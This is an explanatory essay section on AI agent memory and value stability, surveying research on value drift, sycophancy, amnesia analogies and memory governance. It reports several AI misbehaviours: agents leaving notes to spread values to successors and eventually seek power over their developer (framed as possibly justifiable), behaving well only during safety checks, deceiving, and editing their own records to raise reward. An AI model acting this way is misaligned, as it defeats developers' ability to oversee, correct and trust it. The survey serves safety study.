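Agents might also pass on some values more often than others. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a value is especially likely to enter memory if it makes an agent want to influence its successors. (Memetic spread is the spread of an idea by copying.) An agent that prefers short sentences has little reason to make later agents prefer them too, but one that wants to shape the long-term future has an obvious reason to influence later agents, and can easily do so by leaving a note in shared memory.

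In the essay's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AIs. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note to make later copies care more. Over many sessions, a rare concern could become a strong and common one, and eventually lead the AI to seek power over the developer. According to the essay, the AI's motives in this case might be justifiable.

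The argument resembles the way epidemiologists think about infection. If each session in which the value appears leads, through notes, to an average of $r$ later sessions in which it appears, then one initial session leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

sessions, as long as $r$ is below 1. That is two sessions when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If $r$ is above 1, the value keeps spreading until something stops it.

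Tests before release could miss such a value, as they could miss the refund habit, but unlike the habit, the value could spread without earning good ratings. The argument applies to good values too. An agent that cares about honesty might use its notes to urge later agents to report failed tests. If the argument is right, values that motivate an agent to write about them will become more common. This would be dangerous if many such values are harmful, which depends on what training produces.

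The essay's author called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples of it and nobody knew what kind of memory such values would spread through. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, have since found that agents given harmful goals can pass them through memory to later agents that started without them, though current models don't generally pursue such goals. Researchers still don't know how often an agent would develop such a goal by itself.

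### Character without remembered events

People with amnesia provide some evidence about how far character depends on memory. More than ten years after a motorcycle accident left K.C. with amnesia, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him twice to rate himself on a list of personality traits. His two sets of ratings agreed 78% of the time, and his ratings agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time, as Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides report in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (2002).

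These figures are informative because they matched his mother's view of the quiet man K.C. had become since the accident, not the daredevil he had been before it. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, regard this as especially convincing evidence because K.C. couldn't recall any event that might have taught him what he was now like.

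There are two main explanations. Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, argues that K.C. could still add facts about himself to his semantic memory, which his injury had largely spared. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that a patient can instead imagine a situation, notice how they feel inclined to act and judge their character from that, without needing any stored knowledge about themselves. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to test someone soon after a personality change, before the person had time to learn about it.

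Other patients know themselves less well. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes R, a man with profound amnesia who became outgoing after his brain damage. According to his family, he still saw himself as somewhat closer to the introvert he had been. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, also described her earlier personality, which Klein attributes to her inability to add new knowledge to semantic memory.

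Feelings can also outlast the memory of their cause. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010), Feinstein, Duff and Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to five people with severe amnesia. Five to 10 minutes later, the patients remembered little or nothing of the clips, but their emotions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes one woman who cried for several minutes at the sad clips and later couldn't recall a single detail of them, yet stayed sad for more than half an hour.

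Damage to the hippocampus can affect moral judgement too. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave moral dilemmas to five patients with this damage. In one, a submarine is short of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying. The patients rejected such harmful acts more often than 11 people without brain damage did, and said they had followed their emotional instinct. The researchers think the patients couldn't picture the scene and its consequences well enough to overcome their horror at killing. If so, the difference came from weaker imagination rather than from forgotten events.

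The clinical evidence shows little more than that a person can keep a stable character without remembering events, and that lacking such memories doesn't prevent every kind of change. K.C.'s personality changed because of a brain injury, not because of anything he learned. None of these patients gained memory after living without it, which is the change that matters for agents. The studies are also very small.

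An agent with fixed weights and no memory is more stable than any of these patients because it starts every session in the same state and can't carry over a mood. In an agent with memory, the closest thing to a lingering mood might be a stored conclusion without its reasons, such as "be careful with anything from the finance team". One of Feinstein's patients said that when she felt really sad, she had to find out why, but an agent that reads an unexplained warning may have no way to learn the reason for it.

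### Tests of stated values and conduct

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after a task. In some tests, another model debated the model or tried to persuade it for ten rounds. In others, the model read long political texts or did its own research online. To measure behavior, the researchers also had the model choose between actions that implied opposite views, such as whether to book a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

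| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Arguments changed the models' views much more than reading or research did. But the debates were about moral dilemmas and risky requests, and the other tests were about politics, so the subject may explain part of the gap. The researchers also chose risky requests that one model accepted and another refused. The models' views on these were probably easier to change than their views on, say, whether to help with a murder.

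A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, since we expect a reasonable person to reconsider a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument. It is more worrying that Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more than its stated views after a debate, because a developer who only asked for its opinions would have underestimated the effect. In longer persuasion sessions, stated views changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing.

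None of this involved persistent memory, so the changes would not outlast the session. A summary of the debate in the agent's memory could carry some of the change into the next session, but Geng and colleagues didn't test that.

Other research has found more stability. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with assigned values over a long series of conversations. The paper compares the values each character expressed in its first two conversations with those in its whole history. By the stricter measure, values drifted in only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model. The comparison somewhat understates late changes because the whole history includes the first two conversations. The characters' values also came from a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about values instilled by training.

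Memory doesn't necessarily make an agent's character more stable either. *Elder-Sim* (2026), which had models play elderly people for clinical training, found that lasting memory alone made no material difference to how consistent their personalities were. The paper suggests that memory can even add variation, because a model with more memories has more interpretations to draw on. It recommends giving the character fixed rules for how it thinks and copes, and using memory only for events.

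In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether memory can preserve a change after its original cause is gone. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a brief, decisive agent. The agent then built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. In each condition, a second model scored the agent's answers to five problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

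| What the agent had | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| New description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description and memories | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68.$$

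The memories added nothing to the score for decisive style while the new description was in place, but they preserved about two-thirds of the change after the description was gone. A developer who corrected only the description might wrongly think the problem was solved.

The experiment was very small, and it doesn't show that the agent's values changed. The agent's memories recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers, so it may have been trying to please them. The experiment also had no comparison agent that kept its original description throughout and met the same users. If such an agent had also become decisive, the temporary description would have been irrelevant.

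Memory can also affect how an agent behaves in unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored preferences that reflected a user's personality, such as impatience or a concern for cost, and then gave agents professional tasks where those preferences didn't apply. For example, an agent that remembers a user's thrift about travel might choose too few backups for a company's records. All eight models chose worse settings for their tools, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios over several rounds as a stress test, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer errors.

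Memory can make an agent less honest in a similar way. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is usually a response to something in the current request. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that memory can make it last, because the agent may retrieve an old opinion that the user hasn't repeated. Suppose a user once said that a certain diet cured their back pain, and months later asks what research has found about the diet. *PersistBench* (2026) counts an answer as a failure if it leans towards the user's stored belief when it should be neutral and factual.

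These cases are modest versions of what Herd described. The agent still tries to be helpful, but what it remembers about the user changes what it counts as helpful. None of these tests followed an agent for months while it formed and stored its own beliefs about morality, so they give only indirect evidence about his main example.

### Trained character and readable notes

Memory can sometimes override an agent's trained values, but probably not easily. Training shapes every word a model produces, while a note is one passage among many in its context. Tallam thinks that trained values often outweigh simple changes to an agent's description of itself, which is why telling a model to ignore its safety training usually fails. In the stock-trading tests, some newer models also followed their instructions despite a long record of contrary behaviour. However, ordinary work experience made other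 agents less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A belief stored in notes is also easy to remove. A developer who finds a note concluding that "people" includes AIs can delete that line and leave the rest. If this isn't enough, the developer can nearly always reset the agent to its initial state, as Redwood Research points out, though this would also erase everything useful the agent had learned.

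Tallam observes that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Deleting the agent's notes also won't remove messages it may have left in shared code or workplace chats.

The computer scientist Chad DeChant has made the most systematic comparison of the dangers and benefits. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, describes four risks:

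- Deception: to keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people.
- Unwanted knowledge: a household robot could remember private conversations and reveal them to another member of the family, a company or a government.
- Unpredictability: nobody can know in advance what an agent will experience or how it will use those memories.
- Situational awareness: an agent could learn when safety checks usually happen and behave well only then.

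His example of unpredictability is a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbour's apartment for sugar, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. Like the agent that concludes that "people" includes AIs, the robot could do harm without any change in its values.

The evidence for the risk of deception is weaker. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it could write down its reasoning first. But the model used those notes to think within one task, so more room to plan could explain the result without any lasting memory.

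An agent's memory could also make it safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need an accurate record of its actions to check its work. They also need to know what it did before they can explain why it did it. A government could inspect the record to confirm that a company had used an agent only for peaceful purposes. DeChant adds that an agent's history is unusually easy to control. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, even one its developers left out of its training, but it can't look up its own past if they delete the record.

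To keep these benefits and reduce the risks, DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to understand an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Developers should keep memories in a form that they can separate from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

Keeping memory in separate text files makes the first three fairly easy to follow. Training the model's weights on its experience would make them much harder to follow, because researchers can't yet reliably remove particular information from weights.

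The ban on editing is the hardest to reconcile with current practice. DeChant proposes it because an agent whose reward depends on its own report could improve its score by changing the record instead of its behaviour. The ban would also make it difficult for an agent to leave messages for its successors, as in Redwood's example. But many agents depend on notes they write and revise themselves, and an agent that couldn't correct a mistaken note would repeat the mistake. One compromise would be to let the agent revise its notes but also keep an unaltered log, as Lam and colleagues propose, though the log might not show why the agent changed its mind.
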